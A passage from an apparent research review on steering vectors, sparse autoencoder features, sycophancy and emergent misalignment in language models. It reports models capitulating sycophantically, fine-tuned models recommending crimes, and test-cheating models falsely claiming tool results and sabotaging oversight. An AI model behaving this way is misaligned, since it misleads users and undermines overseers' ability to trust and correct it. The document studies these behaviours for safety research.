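The non-identifiability proof compares only the outputs of steered models. But researchers who can steer a model can usually also record its activations without steering, and those activations can distinguish between vectors that steering can't.

Suppose, in the earlier example with (1, 0) and (1, 5), that the model's ordinary sycophantic answers have the activation (2, 0) and its plain answers (0, 1). Along (1, 0), the sycophantic answers measure 2 and the plain ones 0. Along (1, 5), the sycophantic answers measure 0.39 and the plain ones 0.98, so a developer who used (1, 5) to detect sycophancy would flag the plain answers instead. If the second entry never goes above 3 in ordinary text, steering with (1, 5) at full strength also pushes it beyond that range.

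Ordinary activity narrows the choice of direction but doesn't settle it. If sycophantic answers tend to be long, and the second entry tracks length, the difference of means will include some of the second entry even though that entry has no effect. A researcher who wants to find the variable the model itself uses needs both kinds of evidence, because steering doesn't reveal parts that have no effect, and ordinary activity doesn't show which parts do.

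An earlier version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, presented finding a unique vector as more feasible. Its abstract lists several assumptions that would make this possible, including that few concepts are active at once, researchers test in several environments, and the vectors are consistent across layers. The later version says that more varied prompts alone aren't enough. That seems right for steering experiments, since (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect on every prompt.

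Jørgensen and Hansen combined the two kinds of evidence, although for topics instead of traits. They looked for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 that were active mainly on Stack Exchange posts that users had given a particular tag, such as "baseball". Then they strengthened each feature and had GPT-4o score whether the model worked the topic into its answers. The features were surprisingly good at producing the topics they were labelled with, even when the researchers hadn't also selected them for their likely steering ability. For sycophancy, the equivalent would be to use an answer key to find a feature that is active when models give in to users, and then strengthen it.

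### The match with human impressions

The comparisons so far have been between methods for finding one direction. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) instead took hundreds of trait directions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and examined whether they are arranged as people would arrange the traits.

The human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated about 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two scales are close in this data if characters who score high on one usually score high on the other. For example, people who find a character kind tend to find the same character forgiving. For the model, Qwen answered everyday scenarios in the manner of each end of a scale, and subtracting one end's average activation from the other's gave a direction for that scale. Each of 385 scales got a direction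 this way, and two scales are close in the model if their directions are similar.

This gives two lists of 73,920 numbers, each with one number for every pair of scales. The lists correlated at .77. Some of this could come from near-synonyms like "joyful" and "cheery", since a model could easily treat them alike. But when the researchers removed pairs that people treat as practically interchangeable, the correlation was still .71. The worst matches were scales like Coke to Pepsi, on which most characters land in the middle.

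Two axes accounted for 59% of the variation among the model's directions. One ran between traits like knowledgeable and ignorant, or diligent and lazy, and the other between traits like warm and cold. In 1968, psychologists had found the same two axes, one intellectual and one social, in people's judgments of trait words. The intellectual axis also resembles the axis from conscientious and methodical to flippant that Lu and colleagues found in three other models.

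The directions also carried over to new material. Geng and colleagues measured Qwen's activations as it read lines spoken by 256 characters they hadn't used to build the directions. The resulting profiles across all 385 scales had a median correlation of .33 with people's ratings. The profiles went wrong when a character's speech didn't match his nature. For example, Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and selfish, but people see him as a warm companion.

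These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that trait directions are arbitrary by-products of prompt wording, because each direction came from its own prompts and nobody told the model how the scales relate to one another.

The two sides weren't entirely independent, though. Besides naming the trait, the prompts told Qwen to be a particular character, as in "You are Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning", and the researchers chose the characters by their scores in the same human ratings. Qwen's training data probably also included a lot of fan writing about Petyr Baelish. For 220 scales, the researchers could repeat the work without character names, and the correlation fell from .78 to .64, so the names contributed to the match, but most of it remained without them.

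The more serious objection is that people and Qwen may agree because both learned from the same language. English speakers write as though kind people are forgiving, and a system that learns to predict their writing will learn to associate the two traits. Geng and colleagues accept this, and read the result as evidence that the structure is "latent in language". They also say they didn't test whether the model uses the structure when it acts.

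The match is therefore good evidence about what the directions mean, but very little evidence about Qwen's own character. Defenders of the correlate view who accept that trait directions represent concepts would have predicted this result. To learn about the model's character, researchers would need to know whether its behaviour varies in the same pattern, for instance whether Qwen is unusually cruel in the same conversations in which it is unusually cold.

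### Traits that nobody named in advance

In an experiment described in an online post, researchers tried something like this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had the model hold 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each with a simulated user, who played one of 25 types of person in one of 100 scenarios. After each conversation, they asked the model 72 questions, each requiring a choice between two answers. They then used a statistical analysis to group the questions by which answers occurred together.

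It found four groups, which the researchers named tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution. None of these is sycophancy, evil or honesty, and they don't look much like the Big Five. They have little in common with the five traits in Contreras's questionnaire, except that both touch on caution. But Contreras was comparing models, while these groups describe differences between conversations with a single model.

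On the revisionary view, we should expect roughly this. Language models may represent *people* in terms of warmth and competence because that is how people write about people, while we need other words to describe how a chatbot's own conduct varies. But the evidence is thin, because the groups depend on the questions someone chose to ask and the method relies on the model's questionnaire answers, which Contreras found to be a poor guide to behaviour.

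The researchers also trained some versions of the model to show more initiative and others to show less. Training for more initiative worked, training for less worked less well, and both lowered epistemic caution. So even for a trait that came from the model's own answers, the discriminant evidence (evidence that the trait is distinct from others) was weak.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

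Sparse autoencoders are trained without specifying a trait, so they come near the bottom of the table, among the more independent methods. By 2024 researchers had trained them on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and some of the features in Claude seemed to correspond to traits, including one for sycophantic praise. If researchers found that feature without looking for sycophancy, it would be better evidence than any direction built from instructions to flatter.

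Training starts from random numbers that depend on a "seed", so a feature that appears with only one seed may be an accident. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that most features were not shared between autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, then matched each feature in one with its best partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the partners had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in how they detect the feature and in how they rebuild activations from it. By this measure, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared in Pythia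 160M, a small model, and 30% of 131,000 were shared in Llama 3 8B.

Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model from different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent, which partly explains the earlier optimism. Many of the unshared features had clear, accurate labels, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but shouldn't be taken as a list of the features the model really uses.

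Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with about 16,000 features each, to look more closely at which features reappear. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures. The smaller number of features may explain some of the difference, because Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders agree more with each other.

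The average combines two main groups of features. Many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were often about the surface of the text, and 39% of their labels mentioned word fragments, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

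The unstable features weren't just noise, however, because the region of activation space they covered recurred even though the individual features didn't. Suppose that one run finds the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1), (−1, 2, 2) and (2, −1, 2), each divided by 3 to give it length one. No feature in the first set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the second, so at a threshold of 0.7 nothing matches. Yet both sets cover the same three-dimensional space, so any vector you can build from one set can also be built from the other. In GPT-2 the shared region had an effective size of around 60% of the available dimensions, so its recurrence is a looser constraint than it may sound.

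If agreeing, praising and withholding criticism share a region like this, one autoencoder might have a feature for praising poems, and another trained with a different random seed might have one for giving way in an argument. Neither feature would be a mistake. But a researcher who found the first and called it "the sycophancy feature" would be naming something that depended on the seed.

Stability alone isn't enough either. Ninety-six autoencoders of the same design, trained on the same data, are nearly the same method, so their agreement establishes reliability in Campbell and Fiske's sense but not validity. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, still produced features with plausible explanations.

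To test this for sycophancy, researchers could train ten autoencoders on ordinary text, with different designs and seeds, and check how many have a feature close to the usual sycophancy direction. If eight did, the direction would probably not be an artifact of the prompts used to find it. Even then, the feature might represent the concept of flattery rather than the model's own tendency to flatter.

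## Whether sycophancy is one trait inside the model

Searching for "the sycophancy feature" assumes that there is one, but researchers use the word "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some studies count agreeing with false claims, while others count endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, or failing to question how they framed a request for advice. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) calls the research conceptually fragmented. These differences hardly matter if all the behaviours have one internal cause, but if each has its own, a vector built from one may have no effect on the others.

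### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether agreeing with users and flattering them share a cause. If a user says he believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model also answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement. If he says 6 and the model answers 6, that is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not his claim is right. The researchers had no answer key for deserved praise, so they had the user introduce himself as a mathematics professor, who would not deserve to be called brilliant for doing a subtraction.

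A model that accepts 18 − 12 = 5 because it can't subtract isn't being sycophantic. The researchers therefore kept a question only if the model, when asked neutrally, assigned the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any other answer and produced it in at least 40 of 50 attempts. They built nine datasets this way, covering arithmetic, cities and their countries, Spanish vocabulary, comparisons of numbers and general claims.

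The direction for each behaviour was the difference between the mean activation at the end of answers that showed it and the mean for all other answers. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose moderately again from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout, with similarities below 0.2. Four other models showed the same pattern.

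The researchers then steered three models with each vector. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, for two of them.

| Vector | Qwen3-30B: intended behaviour | Qwen3-30B: largest side effect | Llama-3.1-8B: intended behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
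| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Each vector mostly changed the behaviour it corresponded to, although the praise vector had a noticeable side effect in Llama. The measure of praise was narrow, since the model only had to complete the words "you are" and a classifier judged whether the adjective was flattering.

### Two kinds of agreement without two causes

The results for agreement are less decisive than they look. Without steering, the models accepted all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. A vector that made a model more agreeable would therefore raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement at its maximum. A vector that made it less agreeable would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero. The researchers steered toward sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement, so a single "agree more" variable could have produced much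 the same results.

A single variable can't explain why the two directions separate in the middle layers. But one variable for agreement and another for correctness would be enough. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 if the answer agrees with the user, and the second is 1 if the answer is correct. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 0), genuine agreement (1, 1), correct disagreement (0, 1) and mistaken disagreement (0, 0). With equal numbers of each, the difference of means is

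(1, 0) − (1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, −2/3) for sycophantic agreement, and

(1, 1) − (1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3) for genuine agreement.

These directions are at right angles, although neither kind of agreement has its own variable. In early layers, where the model may not yet have computed whether the answer is correct, the second entry would be the same for every answer. Both directions would then be (2/3, 0), and their cosine would be 1.

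Steering could also change each of the two behaviours separately in such a model. Let *a* be its inclination to agree and *t* its inclination to be correct. Suppose it accepts a true claim if *a* + *t* is above zero, and a false one if *a* − *t* is above zero. With *a* = 0 and *t* = 3, the totals are 3 and −3, so it accepts only true claims. Adding 2 to *a* and subtracting 2 from *t* changes the totals to 3 and 1, so the model now accepts false claims too, while its total for true claims stays the same. Subtracting 2 from both original values instead gives totals of −1 and −3, so the model rejects true claims, while its total for false claims stays the same.

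On this account, sycophantic agreement happens when the model's tendency to agree outweighs its tendency to be correct. That is close to what people ordinarily mean by "sycophancy", so the result gives little reason to treat sycophantic and genuine agreement as unrelated mechanisms.

The separation of praise from agreement doesn't have this problem, but it may partly result from how the datasets were built. The researchers varied praise independently of agreement, so agreement cancels out of the praise direction by design. They also added the flattering phrases to the answers, so the direction may represent the presence of flattery in a text rather than whatever leads a model to flatter. Even if a single wish to please produced both behaviours in ordinary conversation, these examples could still give two separate directions.

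### Harder benchmarks

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B, without the knowledge filter, on 2,451 questions that people often get wrong. In one, the user asks what is under Denver airport and suggests a secret military base. Without steering, the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and with true claims in 6.2%, so sycophantic agreement now had room to rise or fall.

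Steering away from sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points and steering toward it raised it by 2.9, while genuine agreement changed by at most 0.2. The genuine-agreement vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. A single "agree more" variable would be unlikely to produce both patterns, so these results are better evidence than those from the arithmetic questions. But the effects are small, even at eight times the strongest dose in the main experiment.

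In a benchmark of longer conversations, where users keep pressing a false assumption over several turns, the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in about a quarter of a turn earlier. The genuine-agreement vector had almost no effect on when the model gave in. Both vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10). Neither changed how much the model praised the user.

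### Facts and opinions

Double dissociation is a standard test in cognitive science for whether two abilities are distinct. Researchers look for one case in which the first ability fails while the second survives, and another in which the reverse happens, as with the memory patients described earlier. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applies the same logic to two kinds of sycophancy.

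In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant disagrees or stays neutral. In both, the user then pushes back, for example with "No, that's not true." Another language model wrote everything up to this point, but the model under study wrote the final reply, so the examples of giving in were its own. GPT-5 sorted the replies and agreed with a human on 88% of a sample. The final dataset for each model had 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies for each type of conversation, with matched average lengths.

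Researchers trained a probe on one kind of sycophancy and tested it on both. They also built a steering vector from each kind and used it on both. Probe accuracy in the table is the chance that the probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The steering rows show how much the rate of sycophancy changed between the strongest steering in each direction.

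| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe on factual replies | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual probe on opinion replies | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion probe on opinion replies | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion probe on factual replies | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Factual sycophancy, factual vector | 68 points | 22 points |
| Factual sycophancy, opinion vector | 64 points | 11 points |
| Opinion sycophancy, opinion vector | 80 points | 59 points |
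| Opinion sycophancy, factual vector | 82 points | 19 points |
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |

The single word "sycophancy" fits Gemma much better than Llama. In Gemma, a vector built from opinions changes the model's behaviour about facts almost as well as one built from facts. In Llama, each vector works much better on the kind of material it was built from. The opening turns and the judge's instructions were the same for both models, so the datasets alone can't explain the difference. Whether sycophancy is one trait inside a language model may therefore depend on the model.

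The double dissociation in Llama is still incomplete. The opinion vector had half as much effect on factual sycophancy as the factual vector did, and the factual vector had about a third as much effect on opinion sycophancy as the opinion vector did. The cosine of −0.11 doesn't settle whether sycophancy is one trait either, since Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors reduced sycophancy while lying nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector. Baez and colleagues compared the vectors at only one layer in each model, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that cosines can differ greatly between layers.

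Sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may look like one trait in Gemma partly because the replies use similar wording. The researchers trained a classifier on only the words in the replies, and in Gemma it scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, nearly as high as the probes. One of Gemma's published replies about a fact begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and one about an opinion begins "You're right to push back." Gemma's shared direction could represent a stock way of conceding. In Llama, the word-based classifier fell further behind the probes, especially on opinions (0.84 against 0.92).

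Using a separate vector for each kind of sycophancy also helped a little. In Llama, one combined vector reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% at best without spoiling the replies. Two vectors with separately chosen doses reduced them to 9% and 7%. Some of this gain may come from having more combinations of doses to choose from.

Models can differ even within one kind of sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small models trivia questions and challenged their correct answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer more often after simple doubt ("Are you sure?") than after the user said the answer was upsetting (50% vs. 38%). Llama-3.2-1B switched more often after the emotional appeal (52%) than after simple doubt (38%).

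### Building sycophancy out of personality traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) tried to divide sycophancy by motive. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, they proposed that it is a mixture of traits from HEXACO, a personality model that adds honesty-humility to five traits much like the Big Five. One mixture adds flexibility and sentimentality and subtracts inquisitiveness. Another combines social self-esteem and patience with a lack of modesty, which should produce more calculating flattery.

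Their evidence is preliminary. They built vectors for sycophancy and the six broad traits in four small models and compared the angles between them. The sycophancy vector was closest to extraversion, but it was also similar to honesty-humility, which is odd because HEXACO describes people *low* in that trait as flatterers. The researchers suggest that modesty might encourage sycophancy. They hadn't yet tested any of the proposed combinations of traits by steering, and a high cosine between two vectors doesn't show that one trait is a component of the other.

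The same team's later paper, *Gotta Catch them all*, tested warmth, approval-seeking and fear of conflict as possible motives for sycophancy. The researchers told Gemma 2 9B to play a person with each motive in 948 situations. Probes distinguished the three motives perfectly from layer 14 onward, although judges who saw only the answers often confused them. But the prompts for each motive contained a different character description, so the model's activations were bound to differ.

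The researchers repeated the test without the descriptions, using 80 new situations. Sixty were each meant to bring out one motive, and the other 20 were neutral exchanges in which honesty had no social downside. New probes were again nearly perfect, but they could have learned to recognise the situations, such as an angry colleague or a chance of promotion, rather than the motives. After the researchers corrected for the general effect of the character descriptions, a probe from the original experiment identified the motive 58% of the time at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing.

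All three motives also shared a main direction, which accounted for about 40% of the variation they caused in the activations. The researchers haven't tried to steer the model from one motive to another, and say their results don't establish that the motives are "psychologically real".

Sycophancy can also look like one thing or several depending on which part of the model researchers examine. Attention in each layer is split into parallel units called heads. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that in twelve models many of the heads that mattered most for sycophantic agreement also mattered most for judging whether a statement was false. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual questions stayed at about 70%. Agreement on matters of opinion used many of the same heads, but there those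 heads added a vector nearly at right angles to the one for factual correctness.

### Three readings of the evidence

The results most directly suggest that researchers should use separate words for the behaviours called sycophancy. By the earlier criterion, that researchers can change each behaviour without the other, the case for separating them is strongest for agreement and praise. For facts and opinions, it is partial in Llama and very weak in Gemma. Vennemeyer and colleagues add that a single sycophancy vector can work even if the word covers several things. If agreement has the direction (1, 0) and praise has (0, 1), examples that show both will give (1, 1), and adding that vector raises both.

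Another reading is that "sycophancy" names a family of behaviours that need not share a single cause. We call someone athletic if she runs fast and throws far, without supposing that one muscle does both. Research on how people perceive sycophancy fits this reading. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire with three facets, and models told to be sycophantic scored higher on all of them. But raters viewed the facets differently, associating excitement but not obsequiousness with positive impressions of the model. An interpretationist can easily accept this reading, but a defender of the confirming view can accept it only if the behaviours turn out to share an internal cause.

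A sceptic can say instead that the separation between agreement and praise comes from how researchers built the datasets. Even one kind of sycophancy gives different vectors when researchers use different sets of contrasting examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three vectors for giving up an answer under pressure. The most effective came from replies with an added sentence of open agreement or disagreement, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake." If two sets of examples of the same behaviour give vectors that differ in effectiveness, then different vectors for agreement and praise are weaker evidence that the two have different causes.

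Small samples can also make a direction seem to exist when it doesn't. Aamir and Bin Adil first built a direction for giving in from 52 replies. It seemed to separate the replies that gave in from those that didn't well, scoring 0.81 on the same scale as the probes above, but its score fell to 0.53 on questions they had left out. Both dissociation studies used many more examples and tested on new ones, so they are less prone to this problem.

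### An experiment that could tell them apart

The experiment would need examples that differ in the model's own choices and in little else. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) provides such examples for agreement. The researchers ask a model a science question, then ask it again after a user with an impressive biography has stated an answer. They pair cases where the model switches to the user's answer with cases where it keeps its own. The two cases in each pair have the same question and biography, and differ only in the user's preferred answer and the model's final reply. For praise, researchers could have the model grade an essay, then grade it again after the user says he wrote it.

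Researchers should also build vectors for the *same* behaviour from different material. For example, they could build one from cases where a model accepts false claims about history, and steer with it.

| What is true of the model | False claims about science | Praise for weak essays |
|---|---|---|
| One cause produces all sycophancy | Acceptance changes | Praise changes |
| Agreement and praise have separate causes | Acceptance changes | Praise hardly changes |
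| The vector mostly reflects its dataset | Acceptance hardly changes | Praise hardly changes |

If the effect doesn't carry over from history to science, its failure to carry over to praise isn't evidence that praise is different. Researchers should choose questions that the unsteered model gets wrong about half the time under pressure, so that every behaviour can rise or fall. They should also borrow two checks from Aamir and Bin Adil. One is to repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, to see how well it does on meaningless data. The other is to run it on a difference that is certainly present, such as whether the user pushed back at all, to confirm that the method can find a direction that exists.

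Researchers can't use steering to decide whether to keep "sycophancy" as the name for a family of behaviors, because such a family may have several causes. They could instead train a model to stop accepting false claims and then measure whether it also praises weak essays less. If that praise falls much more than general politeness does, the word "sycophancy" still helps researchers predict what training will change, even if agreement and praise have separate directions.

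## Whether one evil persona lies behind many kinds of misconduct

The word "sycophancy" may cover several causes, whereas research on "evil" seems to have found a single cause behind behaviours that people wouldn't normally group together, such as writing insecure code and praising dictators.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues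 presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the model had learned more than how to write bad code.

Nadaf describes two explanations for why a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves on unrelated subjects. The first is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about who is speaking. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, and would give bad answers on other subjects too. The second is that some of the training changes that help a model write insecure code also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The idea of an "evil persona" fits the first explanation better.

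### How OpenAI found a "toxic persona"

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code had. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

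To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on ordinary text. They measured each feature's activity on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their activity rose. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, then tried the 40 most effective at several strengths. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

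The most effective feature was number 10, the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among those compared. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

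The researchers also found a reason why training would strengthen this feature. Steering the original model with it improved the model's predictions of the answers in all the bad-advice datasets and worsened them in nearly all the good-advice ones. Strengthening the feature is therefore an easy way to learn the bad advice, but it also gives the model the rest of the persona.

### Why the label is less circular

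Researchers usually find an evil direction by instructing a model to be evil. OpenAI's researchers started instead with insecure code and bad advice, and used an autoencoder that had no trait labels. If a feature found this way makes a model talk like a tyrant, that persona didn't come from the researchers' prompts.

But ideas about misconduct entered the procedure in two places. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice on request, so the training text may reflect the instruction to be wrong. The researchers partly dealt with this by training another model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each of its own answers. Rewarding wrong answers also caused broad misalignment, and some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

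The other place was the selection of features, which relied on questions meant to bring out misconduct and on a judge that scored "how evil the model is". When the researchers repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million, and three features for sarcasm also made the top 100. So the toxic persona feature would have stood out without any test for evil, but the researchers would still have needed such a test to learn what it does.

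### Does a direction from one model work in another?

According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built a direction from the difference of means between a fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Steering the original model with this direction made it misaligned, and removing it from many other fine-tuned models made them more aligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report that the directions Soligo and colleagues got from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

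The method can also find dissimilar directions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same subtraction to models that had learned bad behaviour from good examples. For instance, models trained to recommend keeping research data also recommended keeping app users' private data. The rate of misaligned privacy answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 12% and 31%, but the models stayed well behaved on the usual emergent-misalignment questions. The directions for privacy, gender equality and physical safety were nearly at right angles to one another. A model can therefore misbehave in several ways without a shared "evil" direction, which makes the high similarities in Soligo and colleagues' work more informative.

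Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated much of OpenAI's study in four open models. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature, labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", made 62% of answers misaligned.

Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 features per model partly by their labels, such as manipulation or sarcasm, and a fifth of them caused misalignment. As a check, they steered three of the models with random features whose activity had changed just as noticeably. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. The labels therefore predicted the effects much better than chance.

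Li and colleagues found a limit to this convergence. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. The format of the data may be part of the reason. When the researchers rewrote bad advice as code with much the same content, it caused far less misalignment.

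They also tried to reduce misalignment in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. They conclude that no general misalignment direction transfers between all such models.

This last result is harder to interpret than it seems. To remove a direction v of length one, researchers replace each activation h with

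h − (h·v)v,

which sets the activation's position along v to zero. Suppose v is (1, 0) and the activation is (−2, 3). Removing v gives (0, 3), which is the same as adding 2v. If the medical model's activations lay on the negative side of the insecure-code direction, "removing" that direction would have steered the model toward it. The rise to 15.3% would then be a sign that the direction does cause misconduct in the medical model, although it isn't what caused that model's own misconduct. Adding the direction at several doses would test this.

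### A rival explanation from distance

Li and colleagues think emergent misalignment can be explained without a persona. In the model before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between each question's activations and the average activations for the fine-tuning examples. The closer a question was to that average, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (distance and evilness had an average rank correlation of −.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned the answers to particular questions would be.

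To compare this with a persona, Li and colleagues told four models to be evil, without fine-tuning them. Averaged across the models, distance then hardly predicted how evil the answers were, so they argue that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona. But the models varied a lot. The correlation was −.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +.69 in Gemma. A persona also may not have to be equally active on every question. Fine-tuning might teach a model to play a villain most readily when a question resembles the training examples, and distance would then predict when the model does so.

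Two other results make the phenomenon look less robust. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code and on the same code with an educational purpose. Models trained without the educational purpose gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained with it, so the earlier contrast that suggested intent mattered didn't reappear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment seemed to vanish after a few good examples mainly because those examples differed in length from the bad ones.

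### What activates the features

OpenAI's researchers named feature 10 "toxic persona" based on what they saw when they examined it. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable people in ordinary text, and on offensive passages and jailbreaks in chats, especially jailbreaks that tell the model to become a character without rules. Its activation was higher on these persona jailbreaks than on other jailbreaks 93% of the time. Steering with it made the model answer like a comically evil character who wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

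This fits a fictional villain, but that label is too narrow because the passages that activated the feature most strongly also involve real people. They include German airmen of the Second World War joking about houses they had shot at, and a newspaper report on awards for sexist remarks. The researchers interpret the feature as a simulated character with consistent traits, rather than as a trait.

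The other nine features give less support to the label "evil". Several respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice, and others respond to scathing reviews or first-person stories. Sarcasm may help explain why bad advice triggers misalignment, since a satirist and a malicious adviser can write the same sentence. The judge couldn't fully separate satire from malice either, because it could set aside absurd or satirical answers but was instructed not to when they were harmful, even if the model seemed to be joking.

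Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the features that caused misalignment. They found dark fictional characters, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. Fine-tuning on such pages didn't produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did, in up to 10.8% of answers. The pages therefore help show what the features represent, but exposure to villains in ordinary text doesn't seem to be enough to make a model misaligned.

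### Is it really one persona?

If one persona caused all the misconduct, models that misbehave equally often should misbehave in similar ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could differ greatly across eight kinds of it.

OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Models trained on insecure code tended to talk about control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by strengthening any single feature.

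The researchers also studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they were more likely to claim results from tools they didn't have and to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona was somewhat more active in the version based on GPT-4o, so it might be a useful warning sign. In ordinary GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona didn't increase the false claims about tools, but strengthening a separate feature that is active when one character lies to another did.

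This evidence doesn't meet the earlier standard for merging "deceptive", "reckless" and "cruel" into "evil". A better description is that a few related features often become active together and contribute different kinds of misconduct.

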